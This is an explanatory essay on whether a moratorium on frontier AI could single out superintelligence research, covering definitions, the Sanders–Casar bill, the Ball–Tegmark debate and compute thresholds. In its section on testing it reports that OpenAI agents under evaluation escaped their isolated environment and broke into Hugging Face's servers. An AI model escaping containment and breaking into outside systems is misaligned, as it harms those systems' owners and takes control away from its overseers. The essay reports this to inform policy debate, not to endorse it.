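# Can a Moratorium on Frontier AI Single Out Superintelligence?

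## What a moratorium would stop, and what makes it coherent

A moratorium on frontier AI is a proposed halt to some stated part of the work on the most capable AI systems, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold, whereas a ban has no built-in end. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the work of building their successors. The proposals differ a good deal. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal, moved from the language of "pause" to "prohibition". In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department issues safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

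Anyone who drafts a moratorium has to say which work must stop. This is hard partly because people use the central terms differently, and partly because a frontier model is built in many steps, most of which serve purposes that hardly anyone wants to forbid.

### AGI, superintelligence and the renaming of AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it, despite attempts such as *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this leaves open which tasks count and what "most" means. It also lists definitions based on agency, on the ability to do AI research autonomously, and on the effect on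 the whole economy. An AI could meet one of these definitions without meeting the others, and the paper treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold.

The choice of human matters as much as the choice of task. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, uses the median person as its standard, on most cognitive tasks. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) requires any cognitive task that a human can accomplish. Read literally, that is far more demanding. One person can prove new theorems, another can interpret in a Hungarian court and a third can design a bridge, but no one can do everything that humans can do collectively. A system that met this standard would already exceed every individual in breadth, and it is unclear how much the word "superintelligence" would then add. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman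 Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that humans are general at all. They consider AGI a flawed concept even in its most coherent form, and think the field should aim at specialised systems instead.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected the first such machine to be the last invention people would need to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known modern definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

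Bostrom defines superintelligence by its performance. His definition doesn't mention how anyone would build it, so it doesn't help an inspector decide which experiment to stop. Its two qualifiers, "greatly" and "virtually all", are also matters of degree. "Virtually" is needed because some tasks have a ceiling. For example, even the best possible player can only draw at noughts and crosses against a careful child. But the definition doesn't give a number for either qualifier.

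There is a formal measure that might seem to supply one. *From AGI to ASI* refers to the Legg–Hutter score, which rates an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in an environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore weigh most. The highest possible score belongs to a theoretical agent named AIXI. On this scale a superintelligence would be a system with a significant lead over AGI, but the formula does not fix how large a lead is significant, and no general procedure can compute K. The paper itself falls back on an informal description, a system "significantly more capable across the board" than human-level AGI. That is serviceable for discussing how the one might lead to the other. A prosecutor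 would need more.

Companies have also adopted the word "superintelligence". Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* calls it nebulous and contrasts Bostrom's warning with the way the industry treats superintelligence, as both a marketing term and a goal. According to *Pathways to AGI*, Microsoft has its "Humanist Superintelligence", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, increasingly names superintelligence rather than AGI as the aim.

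Then, in September 2026, the US government gave the word an official meaning that has little to do with any of these. On 22 September, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that United States documents would use "super" where they had used "artificial", because the old word made the intelligence "sound fake", as Common Dreams reported. A week later he signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing statutory meaning of "artificial intelligence", which is broad enough to include an ordinary spam filter. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI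 As “Super Intelligence”*, that meaning covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

*What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order changes no statute, places no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. The order gave the president's science adviser until late November 2026 to propose a new federal definition, which only Congress could enact. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) adds that a binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking and might face a free-speech challenge.

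For a moratorium, the renaming is mostly a drafting problem. The order's definition does not apply where the law provides otherwise, so a statute could avoid the problem by defining superintelligence itself. But if a resolution or treaty used the word without defining it, an American agency could read it as covering all AI. The renaming also confuses public debate. One day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump told the UN, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Under his own order's definition he was endorsing AI in general, though anyone using the word in Bostrom's sense would hear an endorsement of exactly what the bill was meant to outlaw.

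"Frontier AI" poses a different difficulty because the term is relative. A model at the frontier this year will soon be ordinary. A rule must either name fixed features, which more and more systems will have, or follow the leading systems as they change. American policy already relies on the term. An executive order of June 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models among the order's tasks, and describes the order as stopping short of licensing. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls and outside audits at every company "training and deploying frontier models", according to Arnold & Porter.

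### How a frontier model is made, and where a rule could attach

The work starts with researchers looking for changes to a model's design or training method that give better results for the same amount of computation. They usually try these changes on small models first. Hardware engineers look for faster chips. A law could forbid certain experiments, restrict publication, license researchers or bar them from some projects. Such rules would act early in development, but a small experiment needs few machines, an outsider can seldom tell what it is for, and a method that reduces the computation needed to train a dangerous system will probably do the same for a translation program.

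Chips are easier to watch because frontier developers train their models on very large numbers of specialised processors in big data centres. A government can count the processors, control their sale or inspect the buildings. The same hardware runs existing chatbots and scientific simulations, so a rule on chips has to cover how they are used as well as who has them.

Pre-training is the first very large computation. A model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During pre-training, software adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions of the next token, a fragment of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Developers measure the effort as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10^11)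 × 10^13 operations, or about 1.2 × 10^25. Developers have to plan a run of that size, so a reporting duty, a licence requirement or a limit on compute can apply before it begins. At that point the developer knows fairly exactly how large the run will be, but is much less certain what the finished model will be able to do.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts mathematical problems, programming jobs or tasks on a computer, a scorer rates the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers can do this in separate rounds on a model they already have. A rule about training runs must therefore specify whether to add the rounds together, and whether the total resets when a second company takes over the model.

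Developers then give the model tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs, and add scaffolding, which is software that lets it keep notes, plan in steps or hand parts of a job to copies of itself. These additions can make the system more capable without changing the model's weights, so a limit on training compute would not account for the gain. A rule based on the abilities of finished systems could, provided that the testers tried the right tools.

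Such a rule would apply during testing, when developers and outside evaluators probe the model for dangerous abilities. A law could order a halt if the model passed a stated threshold, but a system has to exist before anyone can test it. In July 2026, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their isolated environment, got onto the open internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that took effect only at public release would not have applied to that test.

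Companies also often use a model internally before they release it. They can have it work on their code and experiments, including those for the next model. If recursive self-improvement happens, it would happen during this internal use, with AI systems building better AI systems that do the same in turn. Common Dreams reports that Casar singled out this process as a target of the bill.

Deployment is the last stage, when the developer opens the model to customers or publishes the weights for anyone to copy. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Roll Call, firms would submit plans to the government before development and obtain its final approval before public deployment. Approval before release can keep a bad product off the market, but it doesn't affect a system that its developer keeps in-house. Review before development covers that system too, but the government has to judge it on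 forecasts.

### Four questions inside "is it coherent?"

People who call a superintelligence moratorium incoherent may be making any of four complaints, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

The complaint may be that superintelligence is not a separate thing, only a high point on a scale that today's systems are already climbing. Facts about AI bear on this, above all whether general ability and the feared abilities rise together. The vagueness of the word doesn't settle this as much as it might seem to, because a thing can exist while people disagree about how to define it, as Jupiter did during the long argument over what counts as a planet.

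Even if superintelligence were so distinct that everyone would agree on a case once they saw it, a moratorium would have to stop the work before superintelligence exists. Someone would therefore have to recognise, from a plan or a half-trained model, where the work is heading.

Lawyers will ask whether a statute can give fair notice, which means stating the prohibition clearly enough that developers know in advance what is forbidden and officials cannot enforce it at whim. A drafter can often do this with a proxy, a measurable feature such as training compute that the rule uses in place of the danger itself. The proxy only has to be clear, even if it doesn't mark a real division in nature.

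The rule can also be judged by its purpose, which is to prevent what its supporters fear without sacrificing more than they accept. A proxy may catch harmless cases or miss dangerous ones, and it often does both.

A rule can pass some of these tests and fail others. Consider a speed limit of 30 miles an hour outside a school, set to prevent fatal crashes. It fails the test of distinctness, since driving at 31 is hardly more dangerous than driving at 29. It passes the tests of foresight and fair notice, because drivers can read the sign and check their speedometers before any harm occurs. Whether it serves its purpose depends on the number. Limits of 5 and 90 would be just as clear, but residents would soon have the first repealed, and the second would burden drivers little but be useless for preventing fatal crashes. Even a limit of 30 is over-inclusive, because it catches a careful driver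 on an empty road at midnight, and under-inclusive, because it misses a drunk driver going 25.

Suppose the town now replaces the numerical speed limit with a rule against driving at a speed that will kill someone. The rule's target is distinct and matches its purpose exactly. But drivers cannot tell beforehand which journeys it forbids, so it fails on foresight and, as a guide to conduct, on notice too.

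A flat ban on building AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything resembles the second rule, while a ceiling on training compute resembles the first. A critic who shows that no natural line surrounds superintelligence has therefore not shown that a moratorium is unworkable. A town can have a workable speed limit even if no natural line separates safe speeds from unsafe ones. A clear number is not enough to defend a moratorium either, because it might stop far too much or far too little.

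Solving one of these problems can also make another worse. If nobody can foresee which training run will produce superintelligence, a legislature can still compensate by stopping all runs above some modest size. That limit would also stop runs that would not produce superintelligence, and supporters disagree about whether this would defeat the moratorium's purpose. Roll Call reports that Casar said his bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. He would presumably consider a limit that halted medical AI a failure. Someone who thinks that continuing AI development is likely to cause human extinction might accept that loss without much hesitation.

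## The argument that superintelligence research cannot be singled out

Casar wants to stop superintelligence and keep the medical breakthroughs. Many critics of a moratorium think no law can do both, because the research that could lead to superintelligence is the same research that makes ordinary AI systems better. This is the inseparability argument. The people who use it rarely spell it out, and they tend to slide between a claim about what AI is and a claim about what a regulator can know. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

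1. If developers ever reach superintelligence, they will get there by improving general AI systems.
2. Until the results are in, no feature of a project marks it as superintelligence research and not as some other work on general AI.
3. A rule against superintelligence research will therefore be either so narrow that it misses the work that leads there, or so wide that it stops progress in general AI.
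4. So a ban on superintelligence alone has no content of its own. It amounts either to no ban or to a ban on general AI research.

Premise 1 denies that superintelligence research is a distinct kind of work, although superintelligence itself could still be a distinct kind of thing. Premise 2 is about foresight, and premise 3 is about whether any rule could serve the purpose of a moratorium. Fair notice becomes an issue only in the conclusion. If the ban has no content of its own, a researcher cannot learn from it what to stop doing. A legislature could fix that with a proxy, such as a ceiling on training compute, but the rule the researcher obeyed would then be the ceiling, and the objection in premise 3 would apply to it.

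### Dean Ball's objections

The best-known version of the argument dates from October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reprints the text. The signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the public firmly supports it. By superintelligence they mean AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

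Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive and silly. According to Robert Wiblin, Ball does think some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years, but he objected that people had endorsed an aim without a mechanism for achieving it, and that any workable mechanism "would not feel nice to sign". Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast behind The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, signed the statement but concedes that it won't be easy to turn into effective policy.

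Ball objects most to the exit clause. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence. But if a ban lasts until scientists agree on safety, someone has to do the research that could lead them to agree, and Ball doubts that anyone can do it on paper. Later in 2025 he debated Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, an episode hosted and published by Liron Shapira. Ball argued that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence and study it in a confined setting. With everyone else under the ban, only a specially licensed group could do this. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes his term for this, a "sanctioned venue and institution", and reports his worry that the governments in charge of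 it already have armies and police. Ball thought this sounded like "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

This objection is serious, but it is mostly about how a moratorium would end, not where its boundary lies. It is also in tension with premise 2, because officials could send superintelligence research to one licensed laboratory only if they could tell which research that was. If they couldn't, they would have to send all frontier research there. Ball seems to expect something like that, because he also said he did not understand how existing research could proceed under the statement.

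The demand for proof may be less strict than he assumes. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks the realistic standard is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other things. Somebody would still have to gather the evidence, and it is hard to see how all of it could come from the predecessors of an unprecedented system.

In the debate, Ball put more weight on definition. He argued that a ban would need a statute defining superintelligence, and he expected the definition to cover systems that people would want. His example was a model that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, achieved a century of progress in some sciences in a decade or less, speeds up AI research, and is better at law and programming than anyone alive. He guessed that such a model would exist by about 2030 and saw nothing inherently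 dangerous in it. He called it GPT-7 (OpenAI's model at the time was GPT-5) and said that in practice lawmakers would allow GPT-6 and then decide that GPT-7 was too scary. Tegmark replied that the law could impose safety standards without mentioning superintelligence.

GPT-7 might not count as a superintelligence under the 2025 statement. Mathematics, science, law and programming include many cognitive tasks, but not negotiating a ceasefire or running a hospital, so a definition that kept the words "essentially all" might exclude GPT-7. Ball's example is a stronger objection to definitions with a lower threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their proposal, includes any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which GPT-7 plainly would. But GPT-7 may not be a harmless case. It accelerates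 AI research, and a legislator who most fears recursive self-improvement would want to stop it for that reason alone.

Ball does not accept that self-improvement distinguishes the dangerous work. He pointed out that people use iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and that none of those loops accelerated out of control. Tegmark answered that humans had always been part of the loop and had kept it slow. On that view, someone drafting a moratorium could look for AI research that proceeds without people, although companies may hand over such work gradually.

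Ball's position is in some ways milder than the numbered argument, because he holds premise 2 only for the present. He borrows a comparison from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which "Chicago" is a good enough destination when you set out, but you need a street and a house number as you get close. Ball thinks "superintelligence" was useful in the same way when Bostrom wrote about it in 2014. As experience accumulates, he expects more specific concepts, technical standards and perhaps even statutory limits on what people may build. A supporter of the moratorium will ask what happens if superintelligence arrives before these are in place.

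Ball also said that if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world, the outcomes wouldn't worry him, and he expected all nine justices to clear GPT-7. He would still oppose the law. He fears that a panel of union representatives and other interested parties would block a useful model because it displaces jobs. That political forecast is plausible, but with the Supreme Court example he concedes that a narrow question about takeover can get a sensible answer, at least once the model has been built.

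### Opponents with other arguments

Some people say that a superintelligence ban would stop AI without arguing for it. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wrote in ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), "Banning advances in artificial intelligence would be a profound mistake." He listed medical research, productivity and lower costs for families among the things at stake. Castro takes the wide half of premise 3 for granted and doesn't discuss whether a law could stop superintelligence while permitting other advances. This is partly excusable because the bill would also pause other advanced AI.

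Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw AI that frontier labs have already developed. The bill would ban any system with a "precursor" characteristic, one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first on its list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI". The drafters wanted to act before superintelligence existed, so they targeted its likely causes, some of which are already present in current systems.

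Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) opposes the 2025 statement on different grounds. It argues that investors and armed forces want superintelligence too much for a petition to stop it, that a Western ban would drive the research to China, rogue states and criminals, and that the only defence against bad superintelligence is good superintelligence. None of these arguments requires superintelligence research to be inseparable from other AI research. If anything, the argument about a ban assumes that the two can be separated, since a government has to recognise a kind of research before it can drive it abroad. The essay does give premise 1 some support by noting that technology companies also spend billions on AI for automation and personalised medicine. If the same spending pays for all of these, a government can't cut off funding for superintelligence without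 also cutting it off for medicine.

People easily confuse the claim that superintelligence research cannot be separated from other AI research with the claim that AI's beneficial uses cannot be separated from its harmful ones. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests that the same AIs that might help someone design a pathogen could help others develop a vaccine against it. A ban could then mean going without that vaccine, even if every regulator could easily recognise superintelligence research.

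### Why a continuum is not enough

Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called the 2025 statement a "Stop AI" letter. The most direct argument for that view is that AI ability forms a continuum from today's systems up to superintelligence, so nobody can oppose superintelligence without also opposing today's systems. This doesn't follow, because two points on a continuum can differ greatly in danger even if no sharp line separates them. A river may get deeper so gradually that no one can say where the shallows end, but a toddler who is safe at the edge will still drown in the middle. Philosophers know this problem from the puzzle of the heap of sand, and lawyers have long worked with categories that lack sharp boundaries.

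Gradual progress can even make it easier to stop in time. If AI ability rose smoothly and tests measured it well, a regulator could track successive models as they approached a dangerous level and halt development with some margin to spare.

In the harder case, the outcomes are very different, but nobody can tell in advance which path leads to which. Suppose campers light a thousand campfires in a dry forest, and one of them burns the forest down. A forest fire is very different from a campfire, but the campfire that caused it looked like the other 999 beforehand. The inseparability argument needs superintelligence research to be like this, which is what premise 2 claims. A continuum is not enough to establish that premise, and the premise could be true without one.

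Ball and Tegmark's exchange about child labour raises the same point. Tegmark noted that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He has a point, mainly because the facts that matter exist on the day of a factory inspection. An inspector can see who is working at the loom and ask for a birth certificate, even though the age limit may be arbitrary. But the most important fact about a superintelligence research project may lie several years in the future.

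Even if premise 2 is true, the conclusion is too strong. A park that forbids all campfires in August has a meaningful rule that every camper knows how to follow, even if it prevents 999 harmless campfires for each one that would have caused a disaster. Whether the rule is worth it depends on how bad the disaster would be. A wide ban on general AI research would likewise be a meaningful rule, though it would stop a great deal of harmless research.

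Premise 3 also leaves out intermediate rules, such as the 30 mph speed limit outside a school, which prevent much of the danger with tolerable drawbacks. To rule them out, a critic has to show that any rule strict enough to prevent superintelligence would stop more than its supporters are willing to give up. Casar will be willing to give up a different amount than someone who expects human extinction.

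Some supporters of a ban accept that superintelligence research cannot be singled out, and they want a wider ban. In a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, one signatory of the 2025 statement wrote that no particular development could be likely to lead to AGI yet certain not to lead to superintelligence. The owner of a human-level system that never sleeps, the signatory argued, would need only more hardware to make it think faster or to run many copies in parallel. The signatory therefore wanted the statement to cover AGI too. If this is right, the last step to superintelligence requires more hardware but no research. But running more copies may not be enough, because a thousand average chess players who confer about every move would still lose to a grandmaster.

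### Sorting six projects

A hypothetical case can test premise 2. A country has banned only superintelligence research, and an official must decide which of six projects at one company may continue.

The first team is using reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics, with a program that marks its proofs.

The second team has an attention method that needs less computation. Attention is the step in which a model compares each token of a text with the others to find which ones are relevant to it. In standard attention, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 10^10. If the model could pick out 1,000 relevant tokens for each one and ignore the rest, it would need 10^8, a hundredth as many.

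A third team is giving the model a longer memory, so that it can resume a job it left weeks ago. The fourth works on interpretability, which means finding out what a model's internal computations represent, for instance whether it is about to deceive its user. The fifth is building an agent that reads the medical literature, proposes molecules and plans laboratory tests. The sixth is writing an automated test harness, which is software that sets tasks for a model and marks the answers.

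Suppose the official judges each team by the content of its work. No team is building a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, so on a strict reading of the moratorium all six may continue, including any whose work a superintelligence would need.

The official might instead ask whether a project makes AI more capable in general, but that test would stop nearly every project. The attention method and the memory would have to stop, and so would the mathematics project if practice at proofs improves reasoning elsewhere, which is an empirical question. The harness, interpretability and the drug agent also contribute to general capability, though less obviously. The harness is the same sort of program that marks proofs in the mathematics project, and with other tasks in it, it could help train a model to do almost anything that software can mark. When interpretability researchers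 discover that part of a network does nothing useful, they also learn how to make the network run with less computation. The drug agent has to read, plan, write code and recover from its mistakes, and none of these skills is specific to drugs.

Intent looks like a more promising test, because criminal law often uses it where the same object has lawful and criminal uses. Carrying a crowbar, for example, can be a crime if the owner intends to burgle a house with it. Companies have also been open about their aims. Marketing AI Institute notes that labs at OpenAI and Meta call themselves superintelligence labs. An official could read companies' job advertisements and internal plans, and question their staff under oath.

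Intent does not distinguish between the six projects. If the official judges the company's intent, and the company says it is pursuing superintelligence, then on paper the drug agent serves that goal as much as the mathematics does. If the official judges each team's intent, none of the projects count. The attention engineers, for example, only want to cut the electricity bill. The same attention method could also be a crime at this company but lawful at a nearby university. The company could quickly change its vocabulary, and the word is already poor evidence of intent because American agencies now write "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. Someone can also have the intent without the means. The Mindplex essay calls it a cosmic duty to give birth to superintelligent "mind children", but its author admits to having little power to act on it.

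A superintelligence would also be just as dangerous if nobody had meant to build it. A team that wanted better proofs and accidentally built a superintelligence would not have broken a rule based on intent. Intent therefore can't be the boundary between banned and permitted research, but it could supplement another test. A rule based on intent could keep companies from raising money for superintelligence, or justify a longer sentence for someone who broke a compute limit in order to build one.

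The remaining test is the foreseeable result of the research. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the 2025 statement as ruling out any action with "a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence coming into being". A proximate cause is, roughly, one close enough to an outcome for the law to hold someone responsible. This test has the right target and does not depend on what the research is called. Mowshowitz adds that the statement's most vocal opponents do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so if they are right, any reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time.

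None of the six projects has a substantial chance of producing superintelligence by itself, so the official lets them all continue. But suppose that superintelligence requires four of them together: the mathematics training, the efficient attention, the long memory and the harness. If the company finishes the memory last, the memory team is the proximate cause of superintelligence. Had that team done the same work a year earlier, one of the other teams would have been held responsible instead. And if rival companies secretly have some of the pieces, neither the teams nor the official can tell how many are still missing.

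Recursive self-improvement makes the test even harder to apply. Reason cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If that is correct, anything that makes a model better at programming foreseeably speeds up the development of its successors, including work to give the drug agent the coding skill it needs.

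The official must also rely on somebody's forecast. In Shapira's debate, Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he later said he had made up the figure on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90 per cent if AI companies remained free to launch superintelligence without approval. Neither was estimating what a particular project would produce, but people who disagree this much about the danger are unlikely to agree on what counts as a substantial chance of causing it.

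These six projects are an unusually hard test for a moratorium because all of them are components, tools or applications. In a seventh project, the company might combine everything it has learned, spend months training its largest model yet, and set thousands of copies to work on designing the next model without supervision. The official could see that this project is more likely to end in superintelligence than the drug agent is, even without knowing which component mattered. A rule that applied to assembling the largest systems, but not to developing their components, would avoid much of the difficulty. Ball could reply that his GPT-7 would start with the same kind of training run, and that its makers would surely want its help with GPT-8.

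## The argument that superintelligence can be singled out

People who want to stop superintelligence but keep other AI have to say where one ends and the other begins. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, used that model as the limit. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Other AI development could continue, including work to make existing systems more accurate, safer and easier to interpret. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signatories (Fortune, 2023), and the total later passed 31,000.

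"More powerful than GPT-4" was not a definite limit, because a developer can't measure a model's abilities before training it, and a new model might write better programs than GPT-4 but worse French. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, said that most researchers considered training compute a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but it didn't propose a number. Elsewhere it described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", which researchers would usually take to mean models with more parameters. These readings can conflict, because a company might surpass GPT-4's abilities by training a model with fewer parameters on better text, using no more computation.

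No major lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If the limit was on larger training runs, OpenAI, the leading company, may have been following it at the time without agreeing to it.

A limit set somewhat above GPT-4's training compute might have allowed much of the progress that followed. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, cites estimates that the leading models of mid-2024 had used within a factor of a few of GPT-4's training compute. On a test of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56 per cent, while its later models o1 and o3 scored 78 and 88 per cent, against about 70 for human experts. Aguirre attributes the newer models' reasoning to more reinforcement learning and to more computation while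 they work on an answer.

The letter also had a political downside. Zvi Mowshowitz declined to sign it but was at first glad that it existed. He now considers that a mistake, because opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about future AI, as if they all wanted an immediate pause.

### The 2025 statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again, this time targeting a technology that did not yet exist. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Whether anyone could meet those conditions is a separate question. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, considered the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's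 national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but this definition is in the introductory paragraph, not in the call for a prohibition. "All humans" sets the bar at the best person for each task, "significantly" excludes a narrow win, and "essentially all" excludes a system that excels only in mathematics and science. The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence more loosely, as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that narrowly beat the best people at 60 per cent of tasks would meet the announcement's definition but fall well short of the statement's. Bloomberg Government's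 *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) paraphrased the target as AI "vastly more capable than humans", which sounds more demanding than either. These differences hardly matter in a petition, but in a criminal statute they could decide whether a company had broken the law.

The signatories also differ about what kind of measure they endorsed. The Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, told the institute that the measure was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and that he saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

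They left the mechanism open on purpose. The aim, according to the introductory paragraph, is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A hundred legislators might each privately oppose superintelligence but stay silent because each expects to be alone. A public list of names can change that before anyone has drafted a bill. Mowshowitz reports that the blogger Scott Alexander defended the statement by arguing that people first establish that they care about a goal, then come up with specific plans. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, signed because he thought the statement was basically common sense, and said that much work remained to turn it into policy. Others have begun to suggest steps. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before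 It's Too Late*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, the former defence secretary Des Browne proposes that Britain prohibit superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition of states to prohibit it globally.

This is a reasonable defence of a petition. Abolitionists could call for an end to slavery without first drafting the compensation clauses. But people who agree about an outcome may disagree about nearly every step towards preventing it. A signatory who expects superintelligence in 30 years can sign without wanting to stop any current project, while one who expects it in two years may want to stop most frontier training. Both could endorse the whole statement and disagree only when someone proposed a threshold.

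### A declared goal and a margin

One reason to think superintelligence can be singled out is that companies say they are trying to build it. The statement's introduction notes that many leading AI companies have the "stated goal" of building superintelligence in the coming decade. If investors can fund that goal and engineers can apply for jobs pursuing it, the companies can't easily dismiss the word as meaningless when a legislator uses it.

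A government can also use declared goals to decide which companies to watch. In 2023 the institute stressed that only a very small pool of companies could train models beyond GPT-4. With a short list of companies, an official doesn't have to search every university for a secret project. But a declared goal is a better guide to the companies than to the work, for the same reasons that intent was a poor way to sort the six projects. Aguirre points out that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all founded to develop AGI. If such a company now calls its goal superintelligence but continues much the same research, an official can't tell from the new name which part of the research to stop.

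Supporters can answer that they don't need to find exactly where superintelligence research begins if they can stop well before superintelligence. They can argue that useful tools are a long way from superintelligence, so a legislature can set the limit somewhere in between. Hardin quotes the actor Stephen Fry, another signatory, who called superintelligence "a frontier too far".

Some evidence suggests that AI can be valuable even when it is far from the frontier. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, according to Aguirre. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth if developers kept refining them. Webb's figure is only a forecast, and neither example rules out that some cures will require much more capable general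 systems. Aguirre accepts that his plan would delay some medical advances, which he calls "a real cost".

The further AI can advance between tests, the wider the margin must be. Suppose a test gives today's best system a score of 50, and catastrophe becomes possible at 100. If each generation of models adds about 10 points, a limit at 70 leaves room for error, even if developers overshoot by a generation. But if one generation can add 60 points, a company with a lawful system at 69 could reach 129 with its next one.

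Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to fear such a jump. Aguirre describes progressively shorter feedback loops. Human researchers with AI assistance take a year or two to develop a model. AI systems can generate training data for their successors over months, and they may eventually build their own tools in days or weeks. He considers the faster loops speculative. But if they are possible, the limit has to come before AI can do most AI research, which could put it uncomfortably close to systems that people already use.

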